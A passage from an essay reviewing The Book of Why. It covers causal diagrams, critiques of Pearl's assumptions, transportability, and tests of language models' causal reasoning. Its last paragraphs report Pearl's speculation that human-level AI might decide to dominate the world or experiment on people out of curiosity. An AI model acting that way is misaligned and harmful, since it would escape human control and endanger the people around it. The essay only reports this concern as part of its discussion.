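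Causal discovery uses these tests to look for the diagram itself. For example, flat batteries and empty fuel tanks may be unrelated among cars in general. But among cars that won't start, those with a full tank are more likely to have a flat battery. If these are the only relevant variables, this pattern shows that the arrows run from the battery and the tank to the failure to start. The researcher has to list all the relevant variables first, however, and hidden ones need special treatment. With extra assumptions about the form of the relationships, researchers can work out the direction of more arrows. Wang and colleagues warn that these assumptions often fail when an intermediate step is unmeasured, which is nearly always the case.

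Halpern wanted more in the book about Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, leading researchers on causal discovery whom he calls the "CMU school", after Carnegie Mellon University. Maudlin, who was a graduate student in Pittsburgh when Glymour's group was developing its methods, thought that knowing this work could have saved Pearl "literally years of effort". Pearl replied in *On Tim Maudlin’s Review of The Book of Why* (2019), a post on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, that he had known Glymour's project intimately in the 1980s. He said he had challenged his 22,000 Twitter followers to name one idea from philosophy before 1990 that would have saved him even a day or two.

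Asking experts to supply the arrows is not a simple solution either. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) reports a survey in which 20 people judged causal links among the eight variables in a simplified model of lung disease. Some were confident about nearly every link, while others' confidence varied widely between links.

### Are randomized trials the gold standard?

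Pearl and Mackenzie write that once we understand why randomized trials work, there is no need to "put them on a pedestal". Assigning the treatment by chance removes every other arrow into it in the causal diagram. In their theory, a treatment that is free of confounding without being randomized is just as good for finding the causal effect.

Aronow and Sävje accept the logic but think it leaves out why scientists value trials. Outside a trial, a sceptic can always suggest another confounder, whereas the argument in a trial is about whether the researchers followed the protocol, which is much easier to check. Maudlin similarly writes that a trial needs no initial causal hypothesis, but that Pearl's methods can give equally strong evidence only if the diagram is accurate.

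The blood-pressure example supports the critics. In a large trial that assigned the drug by coin toss, the gap would be about 0.10 if blood pressure was a confounder and about 0.34 if it was a mediator. Researchers could measure the effect without knowing which diagram was right, and the result would help them identify the right one. But trials are often expensive, and some would be monstrous, such as Maudlin's example of forcing randomly chosen infants to smoke two packs a day. Diagrams are most useful where trials are impossible, but researchers can also use them to avoid spoiling a good trial by adjusting for the wrong variable, as the tutoring example shows.

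### Assumptions that a diagram does not show

Aronow and Sävje also complain that Pearl does not tell readers how much he assumes. Robins's 1986 model makes fewer assumptions about independence than Pearl's. The extra assumptions let Pearl answer more questions, but no experiment could test them.

They matter when researchers divide an effect into parts. Suppose again that the drug lowers blood pressure and raises the recovery rate by 0.34. To find how much of this increase does not depend on blood pressure, Pearl asks how patients would fare if they took the drug but kept the blood pressure they would have had without it. His formula gives a recovery rate of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, which is 0.10 above the rate of 0.48 without the drug. The formula assumes that a patient's blood pressure without the drug is unrelated to how they would fare with the drug at any given pressure. Nobody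 can check this, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. The book gives readers a "green light" for this kind of analysis, which Robins thought required assumptions too strong for his own applications.

Wang and colleagues, including Robins, calculate that when the confounder, treatment and outcome are all yes-or-no variables, Pearl's model adds 104 mathematical constraints to the usual assumption of no unmeasured confounding. None of these constraints is needed to find the average effect, and they point out that the proof of the back-door rule does not use them. The criticism therefore applies to Pearl's work on mediation and counterfactuals but not to back-door adjustment.

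Maudlin doubts that counterfactuals deserve a separate rung. If you know that dropping a lamp would shatter it, and you don't drop it, you must accept that it would have shattered if you had. Pearl replied that you can calculate average effects just by erasing arrows, without counterfactuals. An example from Wang and colleagues supports keeping the two rungs apart. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin toss, and you guess heads and lose. On average, guessing tails instead of heads makes no difference, but on this toss it would have won you the money. The lamp example doesn't show this distinction because holding on to the lamp teaches you nothing new about what would happen if you dropped it.

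Another problem is that the arrows of a diagram can't express assumptions about the size, shape or direction of effects, which several methods common in economics rely on. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a place that adopted a policy with the change in a place that did not, assuming that both would have changed by the same amount without the policy. In regression discontinuity, if students who score 80 get a scholarship, researchers compare those just above and just below 80, assuming that nothing else changes abruptly at that score. Studies that use an instrumental variable, such as a lottery for places on a training course, often assume that winning never makes anyone less likely to attend. Pearl and Mackenzie mention instrumental variables as a "special-purpose tool", but Aronow and Sävje object that such methods are immensely popular in the social sciences and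 that the book omits difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity.

Huntington-Klein agrees that diagrams add little to these designs, although the equations behind a diagram can include the missing assumptions. He finds diagrams more useful for choosing what to adjust for and for finding ways to test a model. Pearl (2023), in *Comments on Nick Huntington-Klein’s review “Pearl before economists”*, praised the review but thought it underestimated what his methods offer economists. He had shown a standard model of price and demand to more than a hundred econometrics students and faculty. All could predict demand from an observed price, but only one could predict it for a price set from outside. None could say what demand would have been at a different price, given the current one. This informal survey suggests a gap in economists' training. But Pearl's solution uses the model's equations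 as well as its diagram, so it does not contradict Huntington-Klein's point about diagrams alone.

### How researchers use diagrams

Pearl and Mackenzie claim an "almost universal consensus", at least among epidemiologists, philosophers and social scientists, that diagrams provide a "complete and systematic" way to deal with confounding. "Complete" is accurate in the technical sense that Pearl's rules will yield a formula for any average effect that can be calculated from a diagram and data alone. The claim of consensus has less support. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes diagrams as one of three closely related languages for causal inference, and Wang and colleagues recommend combining all three.

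Many medical researchers have not adopted causal diagrams. Reinhammar and Waernbaum examined 58 studies from 2020 and 2021 that tried to explain the risk factors for a disease or another outcome. The studies appeared in leading medical journals and their sister titles, but only three included a diagram of the assumed causes. Eleven chose variables to adjust for by first checking which ones were statistically related to the outcome, which does not reliably distinguish confounders from mediators or colliders.

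Researchers who do draw diagrams often neglect the step that Aronow and Sävje consider hardest. In *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, Deng and Du (2026) examined 72 diagrams from four top journals. Fifty came with no stated evidence for their arrows, and only 11 cited published evidence. In 39 cases, the researchers' adjustments did not match their own diagram. They adjusted for variables the diagram did not call for in 23 cases and left out some of its confounders in 19, usually because data were missing. Deng and Du did not check whether these mismatches changed the studies' results.

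When researchers disagree about the correct diagram, Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, proposes drawing the rival diagrams and reporting the results under each. Okubo applies this method to whether union membership raises wages. Occupation may affect who joins a union, or joining may affect a person's later occupation, so occupation could be a confounder or a mediator. When Okubo pooled all the possible regressions, a fifth of the estimates were negative and the result looked fragile. But under each of six rival diagrams, the estimated effect on wages was positive and statistically significant. Under a seventh, in which occupation was a confounder before people joined and a mediator afterwards, no adjustment with the available data could give an answer.

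Okubo's estimates of the effect of a job-training programme ranged from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of $1,700, depending on the variables included. The negative estimates came from regressions that left out participants' earlier earnings. Results from an experiment contradicted the estimates that left out earlier earnings and were compatible with the diagrams that showed them as a confounder.

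## Big data and strong AI: the final chapter and the test of language models

All of these methods require someone to supply the diagram, but when Pearl and Mackenzie were writing, many enthusiasts for big data hoped that nobody would need to. Maudlin recalls that *Wired* announced "the end of theory" in 2008, arguing that the flood of data had made the scientific method obsolete. Pearl and Mackenzie reply that data are "profoundly dumb", and they return to the point in their final chapter, *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions*. They hold that no quantity of data can answer causal questions without a model of the process that produced the data. Their examples include whether a gene causes lung cancer, why there are fewer fish of some species, and what would bring those fish back.

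Pearl and Mackenzie do see uses for big data. Researchers can search the genome for genes associated with lung cancer, then ask whether any of them causes it. Large data sets and machine learning also help with the last step of a causal analysis, estimating a formula that contains many variables.

### Carrying results to new places

The chapter's most technical claim concerns transportability, the use of studies from some places to predict an effect in another. In the book's example, an agency wants to know how much an online advertisement for surfboards would raise sales in Arkansas. It has studies from Los Angeles, Boston, San Francisco, Toronto and Honolulu, each of which differs from Arkansas in some way. Pearl and Mackenzie draw a causal diagram of the advertisement, the click and the purchase, and add a marker, S, pointing to whatever is different about each place.

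Boston differs from Arkansas only in something that affects neither who sees the advertisement nor who buys, so its result applies there unchanged. Los Angeles has a younger population, so its result needs reweighting by age. As an invented example, suppose the advertisement raises the chance of buying by 10 percentage points among people under 30 and by 2 points among everyone else. If 60 percent of people in Los Angeles are under 30, the average effect there is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 points. If only 30 percent of people in Arkansas are under 30, the average effect there is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points.

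The Honolulu study is harder to use because Honolulu differs in what makes people buy. Its overall result does not carry over, but it can still help the agency estimate how often people who see the advertisement click on it. Sometimes several studies together are enough when no single one is. In general, an effect is transportable if one can rewrite its formula so that no term contains both S and a do. Researchers can then estimate whatever is peculiar to the new place from observation alone. Elias Bareinboim, a former student of Pearl's, wrote an algorithm that checks whether an effect is transportable in any given diagram.

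Pearl writes that he gave problems like these to dozens of experts on generalizing from studies and that none could solve them. Gelman replied in his 2019 review that statisticians already had tools for this. Reweighting by age is one, and pollsters use it whenever their sample is younger than the electorate. Bareinboim added a procedure for cases where the right weights are not obvious or where no weighting works. In 2018 Pearl had no example of the methods succeeding in a complex case, and said they were too new. They also depend on the diagram as much as back-door adjustment does. If people in Boston differ from people in Arkansas in some way that nobody marked with an S, the prediction for Arkansas may be wrong.

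### A robot that understands "You shouldn't have"

Pearl takes AlphaGo as the typical product of deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks. The program beat the go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and its programmers could not say in detail why it played so well. Pearl admits that people who build systems they do not understand had taken the lead, and that his dislike of such systems is partly a matter of taste. He also objects that people could not hold a proper conversation with a machine that did not share their language of cause and effect.

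Pearl's example is a household robot that starts vacuuming while its owner is asleep. The owner says, "You shouldn't have woken me up." The robot should work out that vacuum cleaners make noise and that noise wakes people, rather than conclude that it must never vacuum upstairs again. The complaint therefore applies downstairs too, but not when the owner is out or the vacuum cleaner has a silencer. Pearl places the complaint on the counterfactual rung because it refers to something that did not happen.

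Pearl uses "strong AI" to mean a machine that can notice what it is about to do and ask whether something else would be better. It would estimate P(Yₓ = y | X = x′), the probability of outcome y if it did x, given that it intends to do x′. The intention is evidence about the state the machine is in. A former smoker who feels like lighting a cigarette, for example, has learned something about his own state, and it is useful for him to ask what resisting would do for a person in that state. Statisticians already estimate the same quantity when they ask how a treatment affected the people who chose it.

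This leads Pearl to free will. He thinks that our actions have physical causes and that the feeling of having options may be an illusion, but a useful one. When a football coach says, "You should have passed the ball to Charlie," he can't list every situation the advice applies to, and he doesn't know which processes in the player's brain produced the bad pass. By talking as if the player had a choice, he gets the player to find those processes and adjust them. Pearl conjectures that robots would play better as a team if they talked to each other this way.

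A machine with these abilities would need at least a causal model of the world, a rougher causal model of its own software, and a memory of how its intentions turned out. The self-model has to be rough because no machine can process a complete copy of itself.

Pearl then argues that such a machine could be moral. He rejects fixed rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which lead to contradictions, and would instead give machines empathy, foresight and self-restraint and let them make their own decisions. He thinks empathy would follow from self-awareness, because it needs the same calculations with another agent added. Once people have built a moral robot, he writes, "many apocalyptic visions start to recede into irrelevance".

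This is the weakest argument in the chapter. Counterfactual reasoning lets a machine work out that someone would have been better off if it had acted differently, but it does not make the machine care. A skilled torturer also needs a good model of what other people feel. *Megapost about causality*, a long and detailed review, is fair to describe several of the book's closing propositions about AI as speculative and unproved, but peripheral to the main argument.

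Researchers in AI were generally warmer. Halpern thought that Pearl's work on causation might eventually matter as much as his Bayesian networks, and on the publisher's page for the book, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research calls Pearl "the heart and soul of a revolution in artificial intelligence". In the *Wall Street Journal*, Pearl and Mackenzie predicted a "mini-revolution in AI" once researchers combined data with causal reasoning. They expected systems that could plan actions they had never seen, apply old lessons to new situations and explain themselves in terms of cause and effect.

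### Why data from one rung cannot answer questions on the next

The chapter attributes the limits of deep learning to an "inability to go beyond rung one" of the ladder. Elsewhere Pearl and Mackenzie say, more carefully, that deep-learning systems will never answer questions about interventions if they learn from rung-one data alone and have no causal model. Both conditions matter, since back-door adjustment can answer such questions from rung-one data, but only with the help of a causal diagram.

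The claim is correct with the conditions included. For example, the reporter's execution records fit both a squad in which B obeys the captain and one in which B copies A, so they cannot show what B would do if A fired on his own.

The same problem arises one rung up. Suppose that in a large randomized trial, half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. A patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway in the first case but not in the second, and the trial cannot show which case is true.

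Bareinboim and three colleagues proved the general result, the causal hierarchy theorem. According to the theorem, for almost any causal model, the facts on one rung don't settle all the facts on the next. A system that learns only from observations, with nothing built in to compensate, therefore cannot learn what interventions would do. The philosopher Tiehen uses the theorem in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test* to reconstruct the book's case against deep learning.

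The theorem concerns what a system learns from, not how it is built. The LessWrong post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* finds it paradoxical that Pearl demands something fundamentally different from statistics and then shows how to build a causal model out of a standard statistical one. There is no contradiction, because a standard statistical model can hold assumptions that did not come from the data. A neural network can hold them too, so being one does not by itself confine a system to the bottom rung.

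AlphaGo, for example, improved by playing games against itself, which means making moves and observing the results. Pearl exempts it for a different reason: the board and rules of go already amount to an adequate causal model of the game. He says the limitation matters in fields like medicine, economics and education, where a system has access only to the surface of a complicated web of causes.

### ChatGPT and the firing squad

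Language models do not meet the condition about data, because they learn from text, and people often write about causes. A medical article that reports a trial contains information from the upper rungs, and so does a novel in which a character regrets not taking an earlier train.

Pearl made this point himself when Mackenzie interviewed him in 2023. He had given ChatGPT the firing-squad story and asked whether the dead prisoner would be alive if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT first raised side issues, such as the danger of shooting people. After more prompting, it said that the second soldier could still have killed him. When Pearl had it consider that both soldiers always fire on the signal and that either shot is fatal, it gave an answer he considered "A+". It also identified the case as one of overdetermination, in which an effect has more than one sufficient cause.

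Pearl said he had had to reconsider his proof. He told Mackenzie that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore" because the data are text. But he denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He said it had no structure to fit new knowledge into, and a user who asked about a problem with the same structure but a different subject, such as inoculation, would have to prompt it again from scratch.

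The experiment is weak evidence for either conclusion. Pearl had already used the firing squad in his technical book *Causality* (2000), so ChatGPT may have learned from two decades of discussion of the story. The extra prompting was within the rules, however, because the mini-Turing test allows the examiner to encode the story in any convenient way. Pearl's claim about inoculation was a prediction that anyone could check by asking the model.

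Tiehen thinks that language models will pass the test and that this will count against the test. He argues that although counterfactuals cannot be observed, the word "counterfactual" can. A system on the bottom rung can learn how likely a sentence about what would have happened is, given a text describing a firing squad, and answer questions on that basis. The theorem does not rule this out, since such a system predicts words from other words. Tiehen also found that ChatGPT's mistakes on such questions were not distinctively causal. The resulting objection is that a language model depends on people who can act and imagine, and who have written down the results. He compares this to Ada Lovelace's objection in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had no pretensions to originate anything.

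Tiehen removes the theoretical barrier, but it is less clear that he shows the test is a bad one. Pearl and Mackenzie's argument that nobody could fake the answers from a list still applies to a new story, because there is no text about it to copy. Whether working out the answers counts as understanding is a separate question, but the fact that a model learned from people does not settle it. As Pearl pointed out to Mackenzie, people also learned most of what they know about causes from other people.

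### Tests on many questions

Larger experiments began soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* (Wu and Yu, 2025) reports results that Kıcıman and colleagues obtained with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It scored 97 percent at identifying which of two variables causes the other, 92 percent on counterfactual questions, and 86 percent at determining whether an event was a necessary or sufficient cause of an outcome. Wu and Yu conclude that language models have "thoroughly disproved" Pearl's criticism of AI, and that ChatGPT reached every rung of the ladder using knowledge from the bottom rung alone.

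The scores refute the flat claim in chapter 10 that deep learning cannot get past the first rung. They do not refute the more careful version, because GPT-4 was not limited to rung-one data. The 97 percent figure also needs careful interpretation, because conventional causal discovery programs use only columns of numbers, whereas GPT-4 could draw on what the variables mean. A system that has read that altitude affects temperature does not need to infer it from the numbers. Wu and Yu recognize this and describe the skill as reasoning from knowledge rather than from data.

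Wu and Yu see a practical use for language models. Choosing the arrows is the hardest part of Pearl's method, and the models can propose candidate diagrams or look for flaws in the ones researchers have drawn. Wu and Yu still think that the models only imitate causal reasoning, and they mention *Causal Parrots* (2023), in which Zečević and colleagues argue that the models repeat causal knowledge contained in their training text. But they leave open the more radical possibility that causal inference is itself just a very abstract kind of pattern recognition.

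*CLadder* (2023), by Jin and colleagues, uses made-up stories to separate reasoning from recall. They generated about 10,000 yes-or-no questions from causal diagrams with probabilities attached, and gave some of the variables nonsense names. GPT-4 answered 62 percent correctly, compared with about 50 percent for guessing, and 70 percent when the prompt led it through the steps of a causal analysis. So in 2023 the leading model could follow Pearl's kind of calculation only some of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced it, and its score is a poor guide to what they can do.

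Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that if an agent keeps making good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings, one can recover an approximate causal model of those surroundings from its choices. This supports Pearl and Mackenzie's claim that strong AI requires a causal model. The proof makes no assumption about how the agent acquired its abilities, so people don't necessarily have to build the model in by hand.

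Language models, meanwhile, no longer learn only from text. As agents they write and run programs, change something when the result is wrong, and run them again, and developers train them on the outcomes. Those outcomes provide information about interventions, some of which is not in any book. In 2023 Mackenzie asked Pearl whether reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, could take a machine to the second rung. Pearl put it at "level one and three-fourths". He said that a program that had tried two chess moves many times would learn which was better, but could infer nothing about an untried third move or about the effect of taking two actions together.

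Chess is a poor example of Pearl's point, because a program that knows the rules can work out where an untried move leads, as AlphaGo could in go. The point is stronger for an untried drug or tax, where there are no known rules to calculate from. An agent then has to guess the effects from similar cases, which requires a causal model or something that serves the same function.

### Pearl's later view

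Pearl later said in The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner* that language models "do not violate" the restriction of the ladder, since they take in information from the higher rungs that people have already interpreted. The explanation is the same as for what he told Mackenzie, although the two statements sound contradictory. The theorem still holds, but it never applied to machines that learn from text.

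He does not expect such machines to reach human-level intelligence. In January 2026 he told Harris (2026), in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, that language models were a step but that more data and computing power would not be enough. Some mathematical limits, he said, are "not crossable by scaling up". For example, he said that language models learn what doctors have written about treatments and do not discover the treatments' effects from hospital patients' records.

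When Harris asked why one couldn't just add the records, Pearl answered that causation does not follow from correlation, which is true of the records alone. But a model that has both the records and the medical literature is much like Pearl's investigator, who combines data with prior knowledge. The theorem does not show that such a model must fail, and it does not limit a system that can also run trials.

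Pearl proposed a stricter test to Peterman. A machine would be given raw data about patients, smoking and cancer and allowed to run some experiments, to see whether it could act as an automated scientist without access to articles on the internet. He thought no language model could. The test would show whether a machine can find causes for itself, but human scientists would also do badly on it without earlier scientists' writings. Pearl's comparison with a baby is better, because a baby has read nothing and finds out which toys make a noise by playing with them.

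Pearl proposes combining the two approaches. Language models would handle the bottom rung, where he considers them "immensely useful", and a calculus of interventions and counterfactuals would handle the upper rungs. He told Peterman that he saw no impediment to reaching human-level AI this way. The publisher's description of Pearl and Mackenzie's 2026 edition similarly presents causal models as "a blueprint for causal AI to learn and take responsibility for its mistakes".

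Pearl is much less sure than he was in 2018 that a machine like that would be safe. "I used to feel safe about AI," he told Mackenzie in 2023. He had compared developing AI to raising teenagers, who think faster than their parents and usually turn out well, but he now imagined teenagers who think a hundred million times faster. Mackenzie reminded him of the book's hope that a machine capable of regret could make its own ethical judgements. Pearl replied that human-level AI would have regret and responsibility but might still decide to dominate the world. He wondered whether it was a blessing that ChatGPT was "so stupid", since it drew money and attention away from human-level AI.

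By 2026 Pearl attributed the danger to curiosity. He told Harris that an intelligent machine has to explore its surroundings as a baby does, and that because people are part of those surroundings, nothing would stop it from playing with them. When Harris asked whether any design could guarantee that such a system would stay on our side, Pearl said he could not imagine one.
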